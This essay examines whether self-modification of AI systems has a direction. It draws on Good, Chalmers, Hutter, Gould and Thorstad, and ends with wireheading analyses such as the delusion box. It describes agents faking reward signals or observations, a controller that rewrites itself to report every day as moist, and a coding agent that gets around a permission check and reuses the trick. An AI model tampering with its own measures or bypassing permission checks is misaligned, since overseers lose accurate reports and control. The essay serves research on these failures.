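# Is Improvement Well Defined for Self-Modifying Systems?

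## Self-modifying systems and what could be meant by improvement

A self-modifying system is one that changes its own program, parameters, goals or learning method, either directly or through its effects on the world. Simple examples are a compiler that recompiles its own source code, a language model that trains on text it wrote earlier, and a software agent that edits the instructions it runs on. Most writing about such systems calls them self-improving, which assumes that the changes make them better. But a program that can rewrite its own code may leave that code better, worse, shorter or merely different.

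The question of what would make a later version of a self-modifying system better used to be purely theoretical, but it now applies to systems that people already run. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate training data, revise their own tools and, in some cases, help improve the procedures that produce later versions.

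### The modification loop

Most of these systems follow the same loop. The current version produces a candidate, which might be a patch to its code, a new prompt or a new set of trained weights. A procedure called the gate then accepts or rejects the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the successor, which replaces the current version and produces the next candidate.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple formal model in which an agent is a program, meaning a finite string of symbols that a computer can run, and every program has a number. The gate, which decides whether a candidate program *q* may replace the current program *p*, is a function *V*(*p*, *q*) that always halts and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The paper separately assumes a score *J* for how well a program really does, and defines *q* as a strict improvement on *p*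 when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).

*J* need not be computable. How good a program is may depend on what it would do on every input for as long as it runs, and a gate has to accept or reject a change before all of that can be observed. In practice, the gate uses a stand-in such as a test suite or a benchmark with a time limit. The quantity people care about is called the true score, and the measurable stand-in is called the proxy score.

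In this formalism, *J* alone defines "improvement", and it comes from outside the loop, which runs without it. Gong and colleagues make the same point in their own notation. They describe a round as generating a set of candidate changes, selecting one and committing it, and they do not assume that the committed change makes the system more capable or safer.

The "self" in self-modification can be a single agent or a whole research organization. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two ways an agent can change itself. It can alter the parameters of its underlying model, because its behavior shapes the data on which the model later trains, or it can directly edit the scaffolding of code and prompts around the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing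 infrastructure can carry out together, without any single program rewriting itself.

Some so-called self-improvement involves no modification. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes methods that get better answers by using more computation on a question, typically without any lasting change to the model.

### A map of six versions

A toy example shows how the loop can behave over time. A program controls the watering valve in a tomato greenhouse. Every night it generates one rewrite of itself and uses its gate to accept or reject it. Only six versions are possible, and each version always generates the same rewrite and gives the same result at the gate, so a map from each version to the next describes the whole system.

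| Version | When it waters | Its gate accepts a rewrite that | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | every third day | keeps the soil moist on more days | B |
| B | whenever the soil is dry | keeps the soil moist on more days | B |
| C | whenever the soil is dry | uses less water | D |
| D | never | uses less water | D |
| E | at noon | loses less water to evaporation | F |
| F | at dusk | leaves the leaves drier overnight | E |

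If the system starts at A, it becomes B on the first night and stays B, because no rewrite available to it keeps the soil moist on more days. If it starts at C, it becomes D, which uses no water. No rewrite can use less, so it stays D and the tomatoes die. If it starts at E, it alternates between noon and dusk forever.

B and D are fixed points, which means the modification process leaves them unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, toward which the process moves from many starting points. The term applies only loosely to a map this small, where B, D and the E–F cycle are each reached from two of the six starting points. If F led to D instead of E, the cycle would disappear and D would be reached from four of the six.

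The grower judges versions by their tomato crop, so to the grower D is a pathological attractor, meaning one that is poor by a standard the speaker has stated. By the standard of water saved, D is the best version in the map. The arrows show only that change stops at both B and D, not which ending is good.

B and C have the same policy for watering, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of an agent's actions and observations. They are still different programs, because a program includes its gate. An inspector who watched both for a day would rate them equally, but a night later one of them would have stopped watering for good. Two versions can therefore do their job equally well and still turn into different programs.

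The gates also suggest preferences. A utility function assigns each possible course of events a number for how much the agent prefers it. A and B behave as if a season's number were its count of moist days, while C and D behave as if it were the negative of the liters used. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats policy and utility function as separate things an agent can rewrite. On the map, the step from A to B changes the watering rule but keeps the preference, while the step from E to F changes both.

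The cycle is possible because the gate changes along with the system. Each move between E and F is an improvement according to the gate that accepts it, yet two such moves return the system to where it began. If every gate required a strict rise in one shared score *J*, the round trip would need both *J*(F) > *J*(E) and *J*(E) > *J*(F), which is impossible.

It is not very informative in itself that the toy system settles down, because with six versions and a fixed map, some version must recur within six nights, and the sequence repeats from then on. Real systems have vastly more versions, take in new data and involve chance, so they may keep changing without settling for as long as anyone observes them. The interesting question about any of these systems is where the process tends to lead, and by whose standards that outcome is good.

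### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

The most quoted classification of these cases, from Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, has three levels. Plain modification changes how code looks but not the underlying algorithm, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to evade detection software. Self-improvement tunes a system against a well-understood measure, and its returns shrink quickly after the easy gains. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at producing further good versions, and the process should be able to replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, more than once. Under this definition, engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on recursive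 self-improvement.

Yampolskiy presents the three levels as degrees of self-modification, which seems slightly off, because they differ in their results as much as in their mechanism. The same loop could produce any of the three, and an observer has to measure something before and after to know which one it produced.

Yampolskiy's example of a process whose gains run out is an optimizing compiler applied to its own source code. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can execute, and an optimizing compiler also rearranges the program so that it runs faster. Yampolskiy, who credits Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), imagines a gain of perhaps 20 percent on the first pass and 3 percent on the second, with the gains falling to zero after a few more, when the process reaches a fixed point. These figures are illustrative,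 not measurements. If they are increases in speed, the compiler would run about 1.24 times as fast as the original after two passes.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why a self-optimizing compiler stops improving by comparing it to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond, and spends the $500 it pays him annually. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. For compound growth, he would have to reinvest. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and put 80 percent of the payments back into bonds, the sum would grow by 4 percent a year, compounded. The compiler has no equivalent of reinvestment, because its gain is in speed. Running faster lets it apply the same list of optimizations in less time but doesn't add new ones to the list.

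Engineers deliberately build real compilers to reach a fixed point. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build instructions for a standard open-source compiler, describes a full build that compiles GCC three times: first with the compiler already on the machine, then with the result of the first build, and then with the result of the second. The first two builds come from the same source code, so they should translate any program in the same way, whatever compiler produced them. The second and third builds should therefore be identical, and a difference between them suggests a bug. Engineers who run this check treat a version that reproduces itself exactly as a sign of success, so not every fixed point is a failure of self-modification.

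Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working recursively self-improving software was known to exist. The standard for recursive self-improvement has stayed roughly the same since. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise requires that one cycle's improvements increase the capacity for further improvement, and notes that a rising share of AI labor in research does not by itself show this.

### Three claims inside one objection

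People who object to the word "self-improvement" tend to make three claims at once. Each claim needs different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

A system can change without becoming more capable, where capability means how well it performs on a stated set of tasks or goals. The disguised virus is the trivial case. Cases in which every change has passed a gate are more awkward. Moser and colleagues construct one with four tasks and a benchmark that has a time limit. The starting program solves all four tasks but exceeds the limit on each, so it scores 0. Its successor solves one task quickly and two slowly and fails the fourth, so it scores 1. The next version solves two tasks quickly and fails the other two, so it scores 2. Nobody cheated and the gate applied its rule correctly both times, but the number of tasks the program can solve fell from four to two as its benchmark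 score rose from 0 to 2.

Changes that are rational by an agent's own utility function can still make a learnable task unlearnable. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that this can happen if the changes let the capacity of the models within the agent's reach grow without bound.

Higher capability does not necessarily raise value, meaning how good the outcomes are by a stated standard. That standard could be the designers', the earlier system's or the later system's. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score for the task. It then reuses the skill in later work, and a model trained on that work may inherit the shortcut. The agent has become more capable on the stated tasks but worse by the standard of the people who installed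 the permission check. A more accurate measurement of its coding ability would only confirm the gain in capability.

"Improvement" has no meaning until someone names a standard. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and concludes that "No change is strictly an improvement", only a trade of gains in some areas for losses in others. That goes too far, because a version that beats its predecessor at both games, and gets no worse at anything else anyone has thought to list, is better by every standard under consideration. But when a gain does come with a loss, the facts about performance do not settle which system is better. Someone has to decide how much chess matters relative to poker, or accept a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of systems unranked.

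No experiment could refute this claim, because it doesn't predict what self-modifying systems will do. Answering it requires a standard of improvement. Several are available, but they give different results even for the greenhouse. If the standard is the number of moist days, the step from C to D is a disaster. If it is the gate of whichever version is making the change, every move from one version to another is an improvement, including the move to D. If it is only whether the process has come to rest, B and D are equally good.

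## The premise that self-modification has a direction

The expectation that a machine able to redesign itself will keep getting better comes largely from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

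"Better machines" has to mean machines that are better at designing machines. If the ultraintelligent machine designed only a superb chess player, the chain would end there. Good's closing condition is instead about whether the outcome is good for humans, and the rest of the argument gives no reason to expect that condition to hold.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument in explicit steps. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

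1. There will be AI before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest.

Chalmers argues that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He argues that AI will lead to AI+ because people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. If they build it with machine learning, for example, they can improve the learning algorithm.

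Only the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on systems building their own successors. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. He defines each later system, AIₙ₊₁, as one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every system can create the next, intelligence eventually passes any given level, including that of AI++.

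Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis, and his argument relies on it to show that each system can create the next. The thesis also gives the sequence its direction. Without it, a more intelligent machine could still build successors, but the argument would not show that they would be more intelligent than their builder.

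If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the sequence. Chalmers also considers a sequence in which the gains halve, from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation is still more intelligent than its predecessor, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking increases of this kind approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that the definition of the sequence excludes them, because each step must be at least δ. That's formally correct, but it doesn't settle whether AIₙ can build a successor that meets the definition, which Chalmers accepts is an open question. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and says he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused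 on it.

The same reply includes a parody that a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect such an explosion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the gains. AI design may well differ from teaching in these respects, but the form of Good's argument doesn't show that it does.

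The argument's upward direction also comes partly from the phrase "absent defeaters". The proportionality thesis covers only what a system can build. A system that could design a more intelligent successor might prefer one that needs fewer resources, or might decide that creating a successor is against its interests. Chalmers counts such cases as motivational defeaters and thinks they are the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. So even if the thesis is true, the argument gives an upward direction only to a line of systems that keep choosing more intelligent successors.

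### An explosion without intelligence

Many people doubt that all systems can be ranked by a single property called intelligence, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that does not assume such a property. It uses a capacity *G*, which amplifies itself, and a capacity *H*, which people care about. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some specific reasoning ability.

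For any system *x*, let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* that *x* can give to a system it creates. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- *G*′(us) > *G*(us), so we can create something with more *G* than we have.
- Among the systems descended from us, whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), the ratio *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least as large as *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

The second condition is the proportionality thesis again. Suppose we create a system with δ times our own level of *G*, where δ now stands for a ratio greater than 1. By the second condition, that system can create another with at least δ times its own level, and so on. If there are no defeaters, *G* grows without limit.

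This does not yet establish anything about *H*. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that *G* "loosely tracks" *H*, which means that for any level of *H* there is some level of *G* beyond which every system in the line exceeds that level of *H*. If *G* grows without limit, so does *H*.

This premise fails in some simple cases. If *H* = 10 − 9/*G*, raising *G* from 1 to 100 raises *H* from 1 to 9.91, but *H* never reaches 10, however large *G* becomes. If *H* = 1/*G*, *H* falls whenever *G* rises. In both cases the conclusion about *G* still holds, and there is an explosion in the ability to build systems with more of that same ability. But people who care about *H* gain little from the explosion in the first case and are worse off in the second.

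Loose tracking is also weaker than it may look, because it constrains *H* only once *G* is high enough. *H* could fall with each modification for many generations before it began to rise, and the premise would still be true.

Chalmers calls a mismatch between *G* and *H* a correlation obstacle, and leaves open how closely the two correlate. He finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would explode along with design ability than that the capacity to be happy would. He also suggests that some mismatches can be overcome if *G* tracks the capacity to create systems that have *H*, even if it doesn't track *H* itself. For example, brilliant designers might not be happy, but they might be able to create happy systems. Those systems would exist only if the designers chose to create them, so this solution makes the outcome depend more on motivation.

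Chalmers suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make an explosion interesting, if there is one. *G* and *H* are useful mainly because they show what evidence would be needed to support this. To show that a self-modifying system is improving in a way that matters to someone, researchers have to name *H* and measure it separately from the system's ability to modify itself.

### Order, distance and speed

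Chalmers concedes that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. He writes that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Suppose successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each can build a successor with twice its own score. The system at 16 has four times the score of the system at 4, and its successor, at 32, has four times the score of the other's successor, at 8. Design capacity therefore rises in exact proportion to the score. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last system then has twice the score of the second, but their successors score 5 and 3, a ratio of only about 1.67. The proportionality thesis is false on this scale, although the systems are the same.

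A different rescaling can create an explosion where there was none. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a world consisting only of chess. Perfect play exists in theory, so let a perfect player have intelligence *I* = 1, and suppose that the best available program has intelligence *t* at time *t*. As *t* approaches 1, the program approaches perfection without an explosion. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, all players keep the same ranking, and the program's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

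| Intelligence *I* | The same player on the scale 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible here, because a player at *t* + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than a player at *t*. But he doesn't think this settles the question outside chess. His preferred general measure, an average of performance over many environments, also has an upper bound, and he notes that among agents near the top, a very small difference in score might decide which survive.

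Rescaling of this kind changes how much better one system is than another, but never which is better. The claim that each successor improves on its predecessor depends only on that order, so it still holds after rescaling. A claim about an explosion also needs meaningful distances, so Chalmers allows only measures that fit our intuitive sense of how far apart intelligences are. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too human-centered, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. That seems a fair answer, but it means that the direction is relative to a standard humans have chosen.

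Speed further complicates the choice of measure. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and Hutter examines what happens when only speed changes. If an agent and its surroundings speed up at the same rate, the agent behaves the same and notices nothing. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but receives less information per unit of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent's decisions become better informed but less reasoned.

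Outsiders might be no better able to judge. Hutter imagines a society of software agents that runs on ever more efficient computers. Humans could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. The society would also have good reasons to compress its information, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Observers might therefore see only noise and be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from any other strange physical process.

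Chalmers is more optimistic. In his reply to commentators, he argues that some processes would probably not speed up, so insiders could compare themselves with those, and that an explosion would have outside effects. He also points out that enough speed is hard to distinguish from intelligence in practice. A being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, whether we called the difference speed or intelligence.

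Hutter's scenario is speculative, but the difficulty it raises doesn't depend on its details. A process may have a direction by some standard even if nobody who holds that standard can follow the process. Those people's only reason to believe the system is improving would be an argument that it must be.

### Better as what?

Whether or not the proportionality thesis is true, one can object that the word "better" may not have a clear meaning once a system has changed enough. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that a thing can be good or bad only as a member of some kind, such as a knife, a burglar or a stomach.

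Geach's reason is that "good" works differently from words like "red". Suppose you see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You could not find out that it is a good car in the same way, because what counts as good depends on its being a car. Similarly, someone who does not know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity does not know what a good hygrometer is. Geach argues that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to provide any standard of goodness.

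Manufactured objects are the clearest case, as Michael-John Turp argues in *Goodness*, a later article on Geach's distinction. Software begins as a manufactured object with a purpose, so the standard for judging it is obvious at first. But recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense can replace the whole algorithm, and the new algorithm may not have the same purpose.

Imagine a chess program that rewrites itself until it forecasts the weather and no longer plays chess. It is not a better chess program. It forecasts the weather better than its predecessor, but only because its predecessor could not forecast at all. One could call it a better program, but the concept of a program provides little basis for ranking forecasting above chess.

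Geach also argues that a name implies a noun for the kind of thing it names. To keep calling something "the Thames" is to treat it as the same river. Similarly, to say that "the system improved itself" is to treat it as the same X before and after, for some noun X. For a self-modifying system, the most natural choice is "the program that descends from the original by a series of modifications". This identifies the system but gives no standard of goodness, because every successor fits it equally well, including the greenhouse controller that never waters the tomatoes.

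One solution is to compare systems by the role they fill instead of the kind they belong to. A car can be a better means of getting to town than a horse, even though it is not a better horse. The tomato grower can rank all the greenhouse programs by how well they water tomatoes, however much their code has changed. Chalmers's *G* provides another role, since each system in the sequence is a better designer than the one before. These comparisons make sense across very large changes, but in each case someone has chosen the role.

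Many philosophers reject Geach's stronger conclusion that nothing is good except as a member of a kind. They think a state of the world can be simply good. Even if they are right, someone who says that a modification made the world better has to explain what makes a world good, and the system's ability to modify itself doesn't explain that.

### Rising complexity without a drive

Teleology is the assumption that a process tends toward an end. Evolution is the natural test case for self-modification because it also produces long sequences of modified successors. Many people have read its history as a climb from bacteria to humans. Chalmers uses evolution as evidence that human-level AI is possible, but that argument only requires evolution to have produced intelligence once.

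The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, denied that life has climbed toward greater complexity. Single-celled creatures were the only life for five-sixths of life's history, and Gould proposed that the most common level of complexity has never changed. Many lineages have also become simpler. Gould's 1994 essay in *Scientific American* gives a structural explanation for the rise of complex creatures. Life began next to a "left wall", the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that varied at random could not become simpler than that, but a few became far more complex.

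*Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* (2014) recounts Gould's metaphor for this from his 1996 book *Full House*. A drunkard staggers at random along a sidewalk with the wall of a bar on one side. The wall blocks movement in one direction, so he drifts away from it without meaning to.

Suppose a large crowd starts at the wall, and each person repeatedly tosses a fair coin, taking one step away from the wall on heads and one step toward it on tails. Anyone at the wall who tosses tails stays there. After 100 tosses the average person is about 7.5 steps from the wall, and after 10,000 tosses about 79. The farthest person is much farther out. The average distance grows even though the coin is fair, and the most common position is still at the wall.

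A rising maximum is not evidence of an upward drive, and neither is a rising average if there is a lower limit. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), by a critic of Gould, notes that Gould came to accept that the complexity of the most complex species may tend to grow, and that average complexity may have grown too. Gould still refused to call this progress because he considered the growth random.

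Real lineages seem to vary in whether they behave like the drunkard. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) describes one test. If the minimum complexity rises over time as well as the maximum, something is probably driving the trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) tested Gould's idea on the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. A random walk and a steady long-term drive toward complexity both fitted the data poorly. A model in which lineages shift in steps from one favored level of complexity to another fitted better.

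In January 2026, *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* described the mechanisms behind rising maximum complexity as highly debated. In some of the theories it lists, complexity accumulates without natural selection, while in others selection favors specialization and the division of labor. *Beyond the Second Law* (2025) argues that Gould's picture of a single line with a wall at one end is misleading because there are many ways of being complex.

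Even a driven trend toward complexity would not be a trend toward something better. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* criticizes Gould for dismissing functional improvement, and a wing can indeed become better at flying. But we judge that improvement by how well the wing flies, not by how complex it is.

The coin-tossing crowd is a warning for anyone who studies self-modifying programs. If engineers run many copies that change at random and report only the best score so far, that score can never fall and will probably rise for a while. To find out whether the process itself tends to raise scores, they would also have to look at the typical copy and the worst one.

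### When the process has a stated goal

One reply is that self-modifying software, unlike evolution, has designers, who can state a goal and build a test that accepts only changes that serve it. Gould's view allows for this reply. According to a Kirkus review of *Full House*, he treated human culture as a separate case, in which inventions such as writing allow enormous technical progress very quickly by evolutionary standards.

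The reply works for any process whose gate applies one fixed standard and measures it correctly. Such a process has a direction in a plain sense, but the direction comes from the gate, not from the ability to self-modify. A rewrite can also change the gate, as some did in the greenhouse.

Chalmers and Hutter expect different things to happen to the goal over many generations. Chalmers suggests that if people build systems that value scientific progress, it will be natural for each generation to create successors with the same value. Hutter, who doubts that rationality can be defined without a goal, asks who will set the goals of superintelligent systems. He expects people to lose control of them eventually. He then expects agents that want computing resources to win the competition for those resources and soon make up most of the population.

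Chalmers and Hutter each give only an informal argument, and each may be right about different circumstances. Chalmers's expectation fits a single system that chooses its successors deliberately, while Hutter's fits many competing systems. Change among those competitors still has a direction, but it comes from selection, as in evolution, and may have nothing to do with what the original designers wanted.

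### Direction is not rate

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known recent philosophical attack on the intelligence explosion. It disputes the assumption that once machines approach human-level intelligence, their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, and he mostly leaves aside whether self-modification has a direction.

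Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies spent vastly more on research. He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, the whole will run at most ten times as fast. Physical limits also slow growth, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

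All of this could be true of a system that improves with every modification. If its gains start at 10 percent and keep halving, the system always gets better, but there is no explosion. Conversely, a system could change itself very quickly and be no better by anyone's standard. Evidence about the rate of progress, whether it favors Thorstad or his opponents, therefore doesn't settle whether self-modification tends toward improvement.

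The evidence from chess also depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as many points as the weaker player. A linear rise in a player's rating therefore means exponential growth in the player's odds against a fixed opponent. Whether the record shows slow growth in playing strength depends on which of these scales matters.

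One of Thorstad's criticisms does concern direction. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design capacities differed relatively little from an average person's, yet who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with the capacity to design intelligent systems. He suggests that plenty of people at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence but had far less ability to design such systems. If so, a machine could be more intelligent than its creator but a worse designer, and the successor it designs might be less intelligent than it is.

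## Attractors that satisfy the goal signal and end useful change

Even a gate with one fixed standard acts only on a signal, such as a reward, a sensor reading or a test score. A self-modifying system can often change that signal without changing what it is meant to measure.

Suppose version A of the greenhouse controller counts moist days with a probe in the soil. It generates a rewrite that ignores the probe and records every day as moist. The gate compares the two counts and accepts the rewrite. The count is now perfect, so no later rewrite can raise it, and the controller stops changing. If the same rewrite also deleted the watering schedule, the loop would not detect it.

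This is a form of wireheading. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyzes wireheading in an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. It assigns a probability to every computer program that could be producing its observations. Its utility function assigns a value to each history of actions and observations, and its horizon function sets how much the utility at each future step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total utility, weighted by the horizon function.

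The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. It is a function *d* that turns each observation *o* from the environment into the observation the agent receives, *d*(*o*). At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can replace it at any step, because every action includes a program for the box as well as an ordinary action on the environment.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. They call their conclusions "statements" backed by "arguments" because some lack full proofs.

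The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, one that expects 0.9 will do so by about 91 percent, and only one that already expects the maximum has nothing to gain from it.

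The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If it can fake a convincing series of observations in 3 steps, while actually reaching the goal takes 10, it uses the box once *P* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent receives utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, so that all its later predictions are correct.

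Both of these agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive their surroundings. The reward-seeking agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still knows what is happening around it.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It receives utility for observations it considered improbable, because these rule out the most hypotheses about the world. It learns little from observations it wrote itself, so it does not use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that this result holds only if the box cannot generate random observations. Random noise would give the agent an endless supply of improbable observations unrelated to the world.

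Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. That is a good reason only for designers who want knowledge. A designer who wants to grow tomatoes would still need a way to make the agent pursue that goal.

Requiring a proof before every change would not solve the problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Ring and Orseau point out that such a program could still use the box. Its proof would be correct, because using the box does increase utility as the designers defined it.

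In this part of the analysis, the delusion box changes the signal but never the agent's own program. But the changed signal affects any later modification that the agent judges by it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner reward, which the agent never sees, from the observed reward, which is the inner reward after a "self-delusion function" has acted on it. In the extreme case, this function returns the same number whatever the inner reward is, so the observed reward carries no information about which actions or rewrites are better.

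### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, blames utility functions that depend on observations alone. A real picture of two healthy dogs can look identical to a fake picture, so such a function must give both the same utility. People don't always judge their goals from observations alone. Hibbard can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief.

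Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers the most probable model of its environment, *q*, from the history *h* of both its actions and its observations. It then computes utility from the state of the modeled world:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*), summed over *z*

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as what the dogs have been doing. Suppose the utility is 1 if the dogs are well and 0 if they are not, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 that they are well. The utility of the agent's history is then 0.8. If the agent programs the delusion box to show happy dogs, its history includes the program it sent, so in the model, the box explains the picture. The probability stays at 0.8, and feeding the dogs would have been a better choice for the agent.

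This seems the right kind of answer to the delusion box, but Hibbard supports it with two worked examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. It also requires designers to describe something before the agent has learned about it. They might describe a person by name, appearance and photographs, and the agent would look for a matching structure in its model. Hibbard accepts that the search may fail, and that the method cannot work in an environment the designers know nothing about. The search could also match the wrong thing, such as a lifelike robot.

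Hibbard proposes that a separate training function should guide the agent until its model is good enough to use. If that function rewarded accurate prediction, the agent might spend its training behaving like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves. This is less reassuring for a system that can edit its own model, because it could come to believe that its goal is met without using a delusion box. Everitt and colleagues raise the related worry that an agent might adopt an easier goal, but Hibbard proves that, under some standard assumptions, an agent would not choose to change its utility function.

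### The simpleton gambit

An agent with a delusion box can remain as intelligent as before. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring describe the simpleton gambit, an offer that removes the agent's intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can obtain a larger reward than anything else would bring, but it must modify itself so that it can only take one default action from then on.

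A utility-maximizing agent values its intelligence only as a means, so it accepts the offer whenever the offer is worth more, by its present utility function, than what it expects to achieve by staying intelligent. Agents with different utility functions can therefore be persuaded by different offers. The table also includes a fifth type from Ring and Orseau, the survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

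| Agent | Offer that would persuade it to become a simpleton |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | more total reward than it expects to earn otherwise |
| Goal-seeking | its goal, sooner than it could reach it alone |
| Knowledge-seeking | more information than it could gather by its target date |
| Prediction-seeking | perhaps a fully predictable world, if correct predictions still count once it has stopped making them |
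| Survival | none, because accepting would change its code |

The knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box but is vulnerable to these attractors. Its goal is to receive a great deal of information by a certain date, and its definition doesn't require that anyone can use that information afterwards.

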